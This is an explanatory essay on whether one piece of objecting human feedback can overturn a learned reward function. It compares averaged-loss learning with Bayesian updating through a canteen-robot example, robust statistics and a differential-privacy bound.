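# Decisive observations in Bayesian learning and averaged loss: can one objection overturn a learned objective?

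## Can one objection overturn a learned objective?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers a goal from people's reactions to behaviour, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. People may score the behaviour, choose between two versions of it, demonstrate a better way or correct a mistake. The system then acts on the goal it has inferred, which is called its learned objective. This is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each piece of behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour.

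An objection is feedback in which a person marks a behaviour as wrong although it scores well under the learned objective. Suppose an objective was learned from ten thousand pieces of feedback, one of which is an objection. That objection may be a slip of the hand, or it may be the only report of a serious fault, from the only person in a position to see it. How far it can change the objective seems to depend on the method of learning. Methods that minimise average error over all the feedback appear to give each item a ten-thousandth of the total weight. Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses, appears not to limit an item's influence in this way. A single observation can overturn a hypothesis that made it nearly impossible, even after a long run of evidence in that hypothesis's favour.

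### From feedback to an objective

A person can teach a table-clearing robot by rating a short recording of its work from 1 to 10, choosing the better of two recordings, or clearing a table herself as a demonstration. She can also correct a recording of clumsy work by supplying an improved version, perhaps made by pushing the robot's arm to where it should have gone. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated these four kinds of feedback, along with two kinds that attach a value to general features of a situation, and fitted a reward function to each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also covers the emergency stop. An objection can be a low rating, a choice against the version the system ranks higher, a correction or a stop.

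Much of this variety disappears in the learning procedure. In the method used by Metz and colleagues, the reward function predicts a reward for every step of a recording. For ratings, the sum of those predictions should match the person's rating. For comparisons, the preferred recording should get the higher sum, and a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the sums into a probability that the person prefers one or the other. They treat a correction as a comparison in which the improved version is preferred to the original, and a demonstration as a comparison in which the demonstration is preferred to random behaviour. The person's reason for correcting the robot therefore affects learning only through a pair of recordings and a label showing which is better.

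Language models learn in a similar way. In the process that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, developers first fit a reward function to annotators' choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model to make high-reward answers more probable. An annotator's objection therefore has to change the reward function before it can change what the model writes.

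### Average loss and the share of one item

To fit a reward function, a learner needs a measure of how badly each candidate does. A loss measures this for a single item of data, and it is zero or near zero for a good fit and larger for a worse one. For ratings, Metz and colleagues use the squared difference between the prediction and the rating. If a candidate reward function predicts a 9 for a recording and the person gives it a 2, the loss on that item is (2 − 9)² = 49.

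The average loss of a candidate h is the sum of its losses on all n items, divided by n:

R(h) = [ℓ(h, z₁) + ℓ(h, z₂) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)] / n

Here z₁ to zₙ are the items of feedback and ℓ(h, z) is the loss of candidate h on item z. Choosing the candidate with the lowest average loss is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In statistics, "risk" means expected loss over all the cases the system might meet. We cannot compute the risk because we do not know how often each case will arise, so ERM uses the average loss over the available data instead.

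From this definition follows a short argument about single objections, the bounded-influence argument. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and some ceiling B. Take out one item, an approval for example, and put an objection in its place. The other n − 1 losses stay as they were. The remaining one moves from somewhere between 0 and B to somewhere else between 0 and B, so it changes by at most B, and the average changes by at most B/n:

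|R′(h) − R(h)| = |ℓ(h, z′) − ℓ(h, z)| / n ≤ B/n

If ratings and predictions both range from 1 to 10, the largest possible loss on one recording is (10 − 1)² = 81. Metz and colleagues used datasets of 10,000 recordings, so replacing one rating can change a candidate's average loss by at most 81/10,000, or 0.0081. If a candidate predicts 9 for the recording above and the person changes their rating from 9 to 2, the candidate's average loss rises by 49/10,000, for example from 4 to 4.0049.

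According to the argument, no single objection can have much influence, meaning that adding, removing or replacing one data point can't change the learned result much. This goes beyond the arithmetic, which limits the change in one candidate's score, whereas the learned objective is whichever candidate scores best. If replacing one item moves each candidate's average by at most B/n, the gap between two candidates changes by at most 2B/n (0.0162 in the example). A candidate that leads by more than this stays ahead after any single replacement, but with a smaller lead, one replacement might change which candidate scores best. The argument also requires the loss to have an upper limit B, which some losses in use lack.

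Errors in human feedback are a good reason to want each piece of feedback to have only a small influence. An objective that one careless click could redirect would be of little use. Learning theorists call an algorithm stable if a small change in the training data barely changes its predictions, and they consider this an advantage.

A drawback of averaging the loss is that it treats a careless click and a well-founded complaint the same way. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, discuss this problem in the labels from which AI systems learn. When several annotators judge whether a post is hateful, a majority vote removes the minority's judgement entirely, while an average keeps it in weakened form. The minority may include the people who know most about the matter, and Fazelpour and Fleisher cite resulting failures such as systems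 that wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic. They want relevant disagreement to be preserved, but don't ask for every dissent to prevail. The averaging they discuss combines several people's labels for one item before any reward function exists, so it is a different operation from the averaging in ERM. The same objection can go through both, one after the other.

### One observation under Bayes' rule

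A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. The effect of one observation is easiest to follow using odds, the ratio of two probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a horse with 7-to-5 odds of winning has 7 chances in 12 of winning and 5 in 12 of losing.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observation would have had if the hypothesis were true. Dividing one hypothesis's likelihood by another's gives the likelihood ratio, which tells how many times more probable the first made the observation than the second did. The probabilities of the hypotheses after the learner has taken the observation into account are the posterior. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

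posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses a murder as an example. Before any clues, Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer, so the odds of Plum to Scarlet are 1 : 2. The weapon turns out to be a lead pipe, which Plum would have been ten times as likely as Scarlet to use. Multiplying 1 : 2 by 10 : 1 gives 10 : 2, so Plum is now five times as likely as Scarlet to be the killer.

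That clue reverses the order but doesn't quite settle the matter. A single observation can do both, even after a run of contrary evidence. Suppose a woman wonders whether her neighbours have gone on holiday. She starts at even odds and looks at their window every evening. If they are at home, she will see someone moving there on half of all evenings. If they are away, she will see someone, such as a burglar, on one evening in 10,000. An evening with no movement is therefore about twice as probable if they are away. When observations are independent of one another under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, so five evenings with no movement bring the odds to about 32 to 1 that the neighbours are away. On the sixth evening, she sees someone walk past the window. That is 5,000 times more probable if they are at home, so the odds become about 156 to 1 that they are. A single observation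 that reverses which hypothesis is favoured, as this one does, is called a decisive observation.

The movement on the sixth evening was such strong evidence because movement in an empty house was assumed to be extremely rare. Suppose instead that the neighbours often have a friend in to water the plants, so that someone moves behind the window on one evening in 20 when they are away. The likelihood ratio of the sixth evening falls from 5,000 to 10. Each evening without movement also becomes slightly weaker evidence that they are away, but the same six observations now leave the odds at about 2.5 to 1 that they are.

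An observation with a likelihood of zero under a hypothesis eliminates that hypothesis permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this as an extended form of falsification, and also covers the more common case in which the likelihood is very small but not zero. If a hypothesis starts out at most K times as probable as its rival, a likelihood ratio below ε/K brings its probability below ε. A single observation can therefore reduce a hypothesis that starts out a thousand times more probable than its rival to a probability of one per cent, but the observation must be at least 100,000 times less probable under that hypothesis than under the rival.

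The same rule applies when the hypotheses are candidate reward functions and the observations are pieces of feedback. The rule does not contain n, so a new objection multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio whether it is the tenth item or the ten-thousandth. Earlier approvals matter through their effect on those prior odds.

### Counting an objection and taking it up

An objection could reverse the odds between two reward functions and still leave the person who made it feeling unheard. For instance, the robot might switch to an objective that has nothing to do with the complaint. The philosopher Helen Longino's account of how a scientific community should respond to criticism requires more than change alone.

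Longino starts from the claim that data alone never single out a theory. A correlation between a hormone and a kind of behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such processes rather than accompany them. Scientists who share such an assumption seldom notice it, so people with other points of view have to check it. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino sets four conditions for such criticism to work. A community needs recognised forums for criticism, public standards by which to judge it, and equality of intellectual authority, so that power does not decide who is right. It also needs what she calls uptake, which means that criticism changes what the community believes over the years. A field lacks uptake if its journals print every critical letter but its members carry on as before.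 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) adds that the change has to be sensitive to the criticism.

Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, allows a community to take up criticism and still keep an assumption that critics have shown lacks firm support, as long as it does not conflict with agreed data or with the community's other assumptions, values and goals. The community must then admit that the assumption is contingent and "withdraw excessive confidence" in it. By this standard, an objection can succeed without overturning the assumption it targets. A Bayesian learner may have responded adequately if it lowers the probability of its leading hypothesis, even if that hypothesis stays in the lead.

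The distinction between counting an objection and taking it up applies here only in a modest form, because Longino had in mind communities whose members give reasons and answer one another over years, and a rating of 2 out of 10 contains no reasons. An objection is counted when it adds its share to a total, and taken up when its content changes the objective. Suppose the table-clearing robot has learned an objective that rewards speed, and a person gives a low rating to a recording in which it stacks wine glasses. If the average loss rises by 0.0049 and the robot stacks glasses as before, the learner has counted her objection. If the new objective penalises stacking glasses, the learner has taken it up. If the new objective simply favours slower movement, the objection has overturned the old objective, but the robot will still stack glasses, only more slowly. There is a similar, older disagreement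 in philosophy between Karl Popper, who thought criticism served to eliminate false theories, and John Stuart Mill, who thought it also improved the content of beliefs and the reasons for them.

Developers can also record a dissent without acting on it. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on writing the principles that govern an AI system, proposes marking some provisions as contested, much as constitutional courts publish dissenting opinions that a later majority may adopt. A provision qualifies only if the disagreement over it persists after informed deliberation, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a constituency rather than to individuals, so a lone objector could not meet the test. Until someone revises the provision, the dissent is on record but has not produced the change that Longino requires.

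One objection can change the average score in ERM by at most B/n, while in the Bayesian example it changed the odds by a factor of 5,000. The two methods seem to treat a lone objector very differently, but a change in an average score isn't directly comparable to a change in odds, and the factor of 5,000 depended on how rare the woman thought movement in an empty house was. Is the limit on one objection a property of ERM, of averaging, or of something both methods share?

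## One objection against a thousand approvals

A robot clears tables in a canteen, and after each round the diner whose plate it took presses a button to approve or object. Under hypothesis A, diners want the robot to finish fast. Under hypothesis B, they also want it to take a plate only with the diner's consent. The robot has been quick on every round and has received 1,000 approvals, then one objection from a diner who had told it to leave her plate alone. Whether her objection changes the learned objective depends on how much evidence the approvals provide about consent and on the assumed rate at which diners press the wrong button.

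### When the approvals fit both hypotheses

Suppose first that all 1,000 approving diners had agreed to give up their plates, and that the learner knows this. A and B then predict every approval equally well. The 0/1 loss, a common loss for yes-or-no predictions, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the fraction of wrong predictions. After 1,000 approvals, both hypotheses have an average loss of zero. ERM may pick either, and we can suppose that it picks A because A is simpler.

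For the last round, A predicts an approval and B predicts an objection. The objection raises A's average error from 0 to 1/1001, while B's stays at 0, so ERM picks B. The change in A's average is within the limit set by the bounded-influence argument, but it is enough to decide ERM's choice because A and B were tied before the last round.

The objection is one item among 1,001, but it is the only one on which A and B differ, so the choice between them depends on it alone. If one earlier diner had approved after losing a plate without being asked, A and B would have one error each and be tied again. Two such approvals would have kept A ahead.

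How a learner breaks ties also matters. If it had picked B at the start, the objection would have changed nothing. Kutin and Niyogi's *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) gives an example of a very simple class of rules for which one ERM algorithm is stable when a single item changes and another is not.

### How far a minimum can move

Most learned reward functions have adjustable numbers inside them, and the learner isn't choosing from a list of two. Let w be the weight that a reward function gives to consent, and suppose that after n items the average loss near its minimum is (μ/2)w², a bowl whose lowest point is at w = 0. The number μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. A new objection tilts the bowl slightly, by an amount proportional to 1/n:

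average loss = (μ/2)w² − (g/n)w, which is lowest at w = g/(μn)

If g = 1 and n = 1,000, the tilt moves the minimum by 0.001 when μ is 1 and by 1 when μ is 0.001. An item adds curvature only if changing w would change how well the reward function fits that item, and approvals from diners who had agreed add none. If only 10 of the 1,000 items bear on consent, μ is a hundredth of what it would be if all of them did, and the minimum moves a hundred times as far. In effect, the n in the formula is the number of relevant items.

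The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that ERM is stable when the loss on every item curves by at least μ in every direction and has a slope of at most L. Replacing one of n items then changes the loss of the learned result by at most 4L²/(μn). The canteen data do not meet the first condition. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the average loss, which adds curvature everywhere and limits how far one objection can move the result.

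How often a single item changes the outcome depends on how closely matched the best options are. In the simplest case, a learner outputs whichever of two labels is more common among its m items. Rubinstein and Simma (2010), in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, cite a result of Kutin and Niyogi for this case. If the two labels are equally common in the population, the chance that swapping one item for a fresh one changes the output is about 1/√(2πm), or 1 in 79 for 1,000 items. If 60% of the population has one label, the chance falls at least as fast as exp(−m/72), apart from a constant factor. Rubinstein and Simma proved that the 1/√m rate holds under 0/1 loss for any finite set of hypotheses in which two or more are tied for best. The lead of one such hypothesis over another behaves like the lead in a long series of coin tosses, which returns to zero quite often.

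These results are about a typical item, drawn at random from the same population as the rest. They are good evidence that most pieces of feedback could be swapped without consequence, but much weaker evidence about an objection from a kind of round that had never come up before. The tie in the canteen was also different because it existed only in the sample. If diners do care about consent, B is the better hypothesis in the population, and the first 1,000 rounds didn't include a case in which that mattered.

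### Deleting hypotheses

A learner that assumes feedback is never wrong can start with a list of candidate objectives and delete each one that conflicts with a piece of feedback. The remaining candidates are called the version space, a term that Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, credits to Tom Mitchell. The learner keeps both A and B through the 1,000 approvals, then deletes A because it conflicts with the objection.

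Littlestone describes such a learner, the halving algorithm. It predicts whatever the majority of the remaining candidates predict, so whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of them were wrong, and it deletes those. If the true objective is on the list, a learner with 1,024 candidates can make at most ten mistakes. This bound does not depend on how many examples the learner has seen, and Littlestone points out that it does not indicate when the mistakes will come. The same example might recur any number of times before the first unfamiliar one arrives, much as in the canteen.

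The halving algorithm's majority prediction may not match any single candidate, which is awkward for a robot that has to act on one objective. *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018) covers learners that must propose one candidate from the list and then receive a counter-example, a random case in which that candidate is wrong. It proves that if the learner always proposes the candidate closest to the majority, each counter-example removes at least a quarter of the list on average. For 1,024 candidates, the expected total is about 24 counter-examples. An objection to the robot's behaviour works much like a counter-example.

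Deleting A is enough to address the objection only because B was the only alternative. Suppose the list also contains hypothesis C, "finish fast, but never in the evening", and the diner who objected was the first to eat in the evening. Her objection rules out A but fits B and C equally well, and a robot that switched to C would still take plates without consent at lunch. The learner needs another observation to tell B from C, such as the reaction of an evening diner who did agree.

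Elimination also has no protection against mistakes. If a diner who had agreed to give up a plate presses the wrong button, the objection conflicts with both A and B, and the list is empty. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, conclude that elimination is unsuitable even when errors are very rare. They study reports that are each reversed at random with a fixed probability r below one half, and propose choosing the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements, which is ERM with 0/1 loss. A hypothesis that is wrong about a fraction d of cases will disagree with a fraction r + d(1 − 2r) of the reports on average. If 1% of reports are wrong and the robot lacks consent on one round in 1,000, B will disagree with 1% of reports and A with 1.098%. With enough feedback, the learner will find that difference. But in a sample of about a thousand rounds, the difference is about one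 report, and typically about ten reports will be mistaken.

A softer alternative is to reduce a hypothesis's weight after a mistake without deleting it. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) multiplies the weight of each mistaken hypothesis by a fixed number β. Setting β to zero gives the halving algorithm. With any larger β, "No single inconsistency can eliminate a function". The effect of one objection then depends on β and on how much weight A had gained over B beforehand.

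### When each approval slightly favours speed

So far the approvals have given A no advantage. Now suppose the learner can't tell whether the 1,000 approving diners had consented, and that the robot takes a plate without consent on one round in 100. If B is right, most of the diners in those rounds will object, so an unbroken run of approvals is slightly more probable under A.

Assume also that diners press the wrong button 1% of the time. Each approval then has a probability of 0.99 under A. Its probability under B is 0.9802, because the diner may have agreed and pressed the right button (0.99 × 0.99) or not agreed and pressed the wrong one (0.01 × 0.01). The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.9802, so each approval favours A by a factor of about 1.01.

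A single approval multiplies the odds in favour of A by only 1.01. Over 1,000 independent approvals the factor is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, so a Bayesian learner that started at even odds now favours A by about 21,000 to 1. Then the diner who had clearly refused presses the button to object. Her objection has a probability of 0.99 under B and 0.01 under A, where it can only be a slip. The likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of B, which reduces the odds to about 212 to 1, still in favour of A.

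The objection cancelled the evidence of about 462 approvals, but A had more than twice that many, so the learner still believes that diners just want speed. Whether it should act on that belief alone is a separate question. If the diners' mistakes are independent, a second objection of the same kind would bring the odds down to about 2 to 1 in A's favour, and a third would make B the favourite by 46 to 1.

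If diners press the wrong button only once in a million times, the same objection has a likelihood ratio of 999,999. With each approval still contributing a factor of 1.01, the odds of A to B become about 1 to 48. Changing only the assumed error rate therefore lets one objection overturn a thousand approvals. At an error rate of about one in 21,000, the objection would cancel A's lead. The learner could fix the rate in advance or estimate it from the feedback. For example, 1,000 approvals without a slip would be surprising if the rate were 1%.

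After the objection, ERM with 0/1 loss picks B, whether the error rate is 1% or one in a million. Both A and B make approval the more probable outcome on each of the first 1,000 rounds, so neither has any errors before the objection, and 0/1 loss does not distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.98. At an error rate of 1%, then, one objection is enough to make ERM, which averages its losses, choose B, but not enough to make the Bayesian learner favor B. This is the opposite of what the bounded-influence argument suggests.

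### Why dividing by n changes nothing

The two methods disagreed because they used different measures of fit. A Bayesian learner uses the likelihood, and ERM can use it too. The log loss of a hypothesis h on an item z is −ln p(z | h), where p(z | h) is the probability that h gave to z. It is zero if h was certain of what happened, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average log loss over n independent items is

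R(h) = −[ln p(z₁ | h) + … + ln p(zₙ | h)] / n

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this equals

R(h) = −(1/n) × ln[p(z₁ | h) × … × p(zₙ | h)]

The product in brackets is the likelihood of h on all the data. Its logarithm rises with the likelihood, and the minus sign turns the highest value into the lowest. Dividing by n scales the result equally for every hypothesis, so it can't change their order. The hypothesis with the lowest average log loss is therefore the one with the highest likelihood. Chizat (2020), in *Maximum likelihood and losses for classification*, derives this identity in one line.

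The same equation converts a gap between two averages into a likelihood ratio:

likelihood of A / likelihood of B = exp(n × [R(B) − R(A)])

One item moves the average less as n grows, but the formula multiplies the gap by n before taking the exponential, so the two effects cancel. The table applies the formula to the canteen after the objection, with 1,001 items. Before the objection, A's lead in average log loss was 0.00995.

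| Assumed error rate | Likelihood ratio of the objection, B to A | Odds of A to B afterwards | A's lead in average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 212 to 1 | 0.00535 |
| 1 in 21,000 | about 21,000 | about even | about 0 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 1 to 48 | −0.00386 |

A lead of only 0.00535 over 1,001 observations gives a likelihood ratio of about 212, because 1,001 × 0.00535 is about 5.36 and exp(5.36) is about 212. In the last row the lead is negative, so B has the lower average and ERM picks it. With even prior odds, ERM with log loss and Bayesian updating favour the same hypothesis in every row. If the prior odds are uneven, ERM can reproduce the Bayesian ranking by adding −ln(prior)/n to each hypothesis's average.

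The bounded-influence argument still applies to the averages. If the learner assumes that a fraction r of reports are wrong, one clear-cut report can cause a log loss of at most ln(1/r), which is 4.6 for an error rate of 1% and 13.8 for one in a million. Averaged over 1,001 reports, the maximum is 0.0046 or 0.0138. These effects are small compared with 1, but not compared with A's lead, which is also an average. That lead is 0.00995, which is between the two maximums.

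### Posteriors built from a loss

The identity holds only for log loss, and many learners use losses that don't come from probabilities. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, extend Bayesian updating to these cases. Their rule, which other statisticians call a generalised posterior, uses the loss in place of the likelihood:

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × exp(−η × [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)])

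The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the positive number η sets how much weight the feedback has relative to the prior. With log loss and η = 1, this is Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the formula by choosing the posterior that best balances low expected loss against distance from the prior. They measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty for departing from the prior, the best choice puts all its probability on the hypothesis with the lowest loss, as ERM does. Raising η has a similar effect because it makes the penalty smaller relative to the loss.

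The formula uses the total loss, not the average. Bissiri and colleagues require that a learner reach the same posterior whether it takes in two observations together or one after the other, and adding the losses satisfies this. An update with the average in the exponent would not. With log loss and η = 1, such a learner would favour A by 1.01 to 1 after the first approval and still by 1.01 to 1 after the thousandth. Averaging would then limit each item to a share of 1/n, but it would weaken the approvals as much as the objection, and the learner would hardly learn anything.

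Under the generalised posterior, a new observation z multiplies the odds of B to A by exp(η × [ℓ(A, z) − ℓ(B, z)]). If the loss on one item lies between 0 and a maximum ℓmax (called B in the bounded-influence argument, but B is a hypothesis here), one observation can multiply the odds by at most exp(η × ℓmax). This is the observation's ceiling, the largest likelihood ratio, or equivalent change in odds, that it can produce. The number of items doesn't appear in this ceiling.

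For the 0/1 loss, ℓmax is 1 and the ceiling is exp(η). With an η of 1, one objection can change the odds by a factor of 2.7. A factor of 99, as in the canteen example, requires an η of 4.6, and a factor of a million requires 13.8. Littlestone and Warmuth's multiplier β equals exp(−η), so the halving algorithm, where β is zero, corresponds to an infinite η and has no ceiling.

Bissiri and colleagues discuss several methods for choosing η. One is cross-validation, which tests each value on data held back from learning. Another is to match the expected size of the two penalties before any data arrive. They also observe that η is determined once we specify how far a particular observation should shift the odds between two particular hypotheses. If a developer thinks that one objection from a diner who had refused should count 99 to 1 against A, then η is ln 99, or about 4.6.

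That number might describe how often diners make mistakes, or it might only express how responsive the developer wants the robot to be. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) gives a test that separates the two. For each hypothesis, the test sums exp(−η × loss) over every possible observation. If the sum is the same for all hypotheses, dividing by it turns these quantities into probabilities, and the generalised posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one. In the canteen, each round has two possible observations, and under 0/1 loss a hypothesis has a loss of 0 for one and 1 for the other. The sum is therefore always 1 + exp(−η), so the loss passes the test. Using this loss is equivalent to assuming that diners press the wrong button with probability 1/(1 + exp(η)), which is 1% when exp(η) is 99.

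A loss can easily fail this test. For example, if some hypothesis had no loss whatever the diner did, its sum would be 2, and no error rate would correspond to its treatment. McAlinn and Takanashi hold that in such cases the result is a rule for choosing among hypotheses at random, with η as part of the chooser's preferences, rather than a set of beliefs. Bissiri and colleagues still regard it as a valid update of beliefs. The ceiling is exp(η × ℓmax) on either view, but a developer can check η against the rate at which people make mistakes only when the loss passes the test.

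Whether one objection wins depends on whether A's lead is above or below the ceiling. If every approval favours A by a factor of 1.01, then 2,000 approvals give it a lead of about 440 million to 1, and a single objection can overturn it only if the learner assumes an error rate below one in 440 million. But if all the approving diners had agreed to give up their plates, even a million approvals give A no lead. One objection then makes B the favourite at any assumed error rate below one half, if the odds started even. ERM with log loss switches to B under the same conditions.

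## One extreme measurement: the mean, the median and the posterior

Some feedback is a number with no natural upper limit. Suppose the canteen robot waits a few seconds after a diner puts down her fork, and a keypad lets each diner enter how many seconds to add to the wait. Ninety-nine diners enter 0 and one enters 1,000. She may really want to be left alone, or she may have meant 10.00 and missed the decimal point. The robot has to learn one change, m, for everyone from these 100 answers.

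If the loss on an answer x is the squared difference (x − m)², the average loss is lowest when m is the mean of the answers, which is 10 seconds. The extreme answer has only a hundredth of the weight, but at 1,000 seconds it adds 10 seconds to the mean. If she had entered a million, the mean would be 10,000. Averaging the loss does not alone limit her influence, because the bounded-influence argument also needs a maximum loss per item, and squared loss has none here. If the keypad accepted nothing above 60, the loss would have a maximum, and she could move the mean by at most 0.6 seconds.

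The absolute loss |x − m| has no maximum either, but it gives a very different result. Raising m from 0 to 1 second reduces her loss by 1 and increases the loss of each of the other 99 diners by 1. This is true whether she entered 1,000 or a million, so the best m is still 0, which is the median (the middle value when the answers are in order). Both methods average the losses in the same way, but they differ in the slope of the loss, or how fast it changes as m moves. The slope of the squared loss grows with the distance between m and the answer, while that of the absolute loss is the same at any distance.

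### Influence functions and breakdown points

The influence function measures how strongly an estimate reacts to a small amount of data at a particular value. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator:

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

F is the distribution of the data, T(F) is the estimate calculated from it, and δₓ is a distribution with all its probability at x. The influence function is the change in the estimate when we replace a small share ε of the data with the value x, divided by ε. Dividing the influence function by n gives the approximate effect of one item among n.

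For the mean, IF(x) is x minus the mean, which can be any size, but it has a limit for the median. In the canteen, the median did not move because the other 99 answers were identical. If they instead followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the influence function of the median would never exceed about 6.3, so one answer among 100 could move the median by at most about 0.06 seconds, however extreme it was.

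The influence function describes small changes to the data. For large ones, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with arbitrary values. For 100 answers, the breakdown point is 1/100 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest, has a breakdown point equal to that share.

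These differences matter even in small data sets that look harmless. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, re-examines a 1905 comparison of two sleeping drugs, long used in textbooks as an example of normally distributed data. The ten differences in hours of sleep range from 0.0 to 4.6, and the second largest is 2.4. Their mean is 1.58, their median is 1.30, and the other outlier-resistant estimates all lie between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval around the mean is nearly twice as long as the one around a 20% trimmed mean, so the outlier both shifts the mean and makes it less precise.

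### Light and heavy tails

A Bayesian learner must assume how answers scatter around the true value of m. Suppose it assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and its prior for m is also normal, centred on 0 with the same standard deviation. This prior acts like one extra answer of 0, so the posterior mean is 1,000/101, or 9.9 seconds. If the diner had entered a million, it would be about 9,900. A large enough outlier can move this estimate any distance, as it can the sample mean.

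The reason lies in the slope of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that each candidate m gave to an answer. (For answers on a continuous scale, probability density takes the place of probability.) The posterior has its peak where the slopes for all the answers and the slope of the log prior add up to zero, so the slope for one answer is that answer's pull on the estimate. If r is the distance from m to the answer, normal errors with a standard deviation of 5 give

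log-likelihood = constant − r²/50, with a pull of r/25

A measurement's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate. Bayesian learning with a Gaussian likelihood and minimizing the average squared loss agree closely because the Gaussian log-likelihood is the negative of the squared loss, apart from constants.

Other assumptions about errors lead to other pulls. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−r/5) on each side, corresponds to the absolute loss and gives a constant pull of 1/5. The Student-t distribution resembles the normal distribution in the middle but has heavy tails, so values far from the centre are much less rare. With four degrees of freedom, the setting that controls how heavy its tails are, and a scale of 5 seconds, it gives

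log-likelihood = constant − 2.5 ln(1 + r²/100), with a pull of 5r/(100 + r²)

This pull increases up to a distance of 10 seconds and then fades towards zero.

| Distance from m to the answer | Pull with normal errors | Pull with Laplace errors | Pull with Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 seconds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 50 seconds | 2 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 seconds | 40 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

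With Student-t errors and 99 answers of 0, an answer of 10 moves the posterior mean by about 0.05 seconds and an answer of 1,000 moves it by only about 0.001, so the more extreme objection has less effect. Hampel points out that the influence function of a maximum likelihood estimate is the slope of the log-likelihood times a constant, so a learner that picks the most likely m without a prior behaves the same way.

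We can also express the effect as a likelihood ratio. Under normal errors, the answer of 1,000 is about 10¹⁷³ times more probable if m is 10 than if m is 0, though it is extremely improbable in both cases. Under Student-t errors, the ratio is only 1.05. The ratio for a single answer can't exceed about 11 under that assumption, and it reaches this maximum when the answer is about 16 seconds. The tails of the error distribution play the same role here as the assumed error rate did in the canteen's yes-or-no feedback.

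Hampel remarked in 1973 that Bayesians had contributed surprisingly little to the problem of outliers. That year Philip Dawid published conditions under which the posterior returns to the prior as a single observation grows without limit. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan distinguished error distributions that lead a learner to disregard an extreme observation, such as the Student-t, from those that never do, such as the normal. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of such results.

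Their review treats an outlier as a conflict between sources of information. Normal models resolve the conflict by compromise, which can produce a conclusion that contradicts every source. In the canteen, the normal posterior has a mean of 9.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it practically rules out both the wait that 99 diners asked for and the wait that one diner asked for. The objection has replaced the old objective with one that nobody wanted. As the conflict grows, heavy-tailed models typically favour one source and partly or wholly reject the other.

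Which source the learner rejects depends on where the heavy tail is. Suppose it has only its prior, centred on 0, and one answer of 1,000:

- With a normal prior and normal errors of equal width, the posterior mean is 500.
- With a normal prior and Student-t errors, the posterior peaks at about 0.1 seconds. The learner treats the answer as a mistake.
- With a Student-t prior and normal errors, the peak is about 0.1 seconds short of 1,000, because the learner now gives up its prior.
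- If both are Student-t with the same tails, the posterior has two equal peaks, one near each value. Another answer could settle the matter.

A heavy-tailed prior with light-tailed errors therefore makes a single extreme objection decisive. Gagnon's *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* studies the use of heavy-tailed priors to weaken prior information that conflicts with the data. But O'Hagan and Pericchi say that the proofs they review fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use, and a learned reward function is usually more complex than any model in their review.

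### A privacy theorem about influence

Research on privacy has produced a Bayesian counterpart to the bounded-influence argument. An algorithm with a random output is ε-differentially private if replacing one item, in any data set, multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most exp(ε). Someone who sees the output can then learn little about any one person's data. The definition also limits how much one person's data can influence what the algorithm does.

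Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) prove in *Privacy for Free* that if every log-likelihood lies between −B and B, drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior is 4B-differentially private, whatever the prior.

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood on all the data, divided by a total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-likelihood of a single item always lies between −B and B, so changing one item changes the likelihood of each hypothesis by a factor of at most exp(2B). The total is a weighted sum of these likelihoods, so it also changes by a factor of at most exp(2B). Together, these changes alter the posterior probability by a factor of at most exp(4B).

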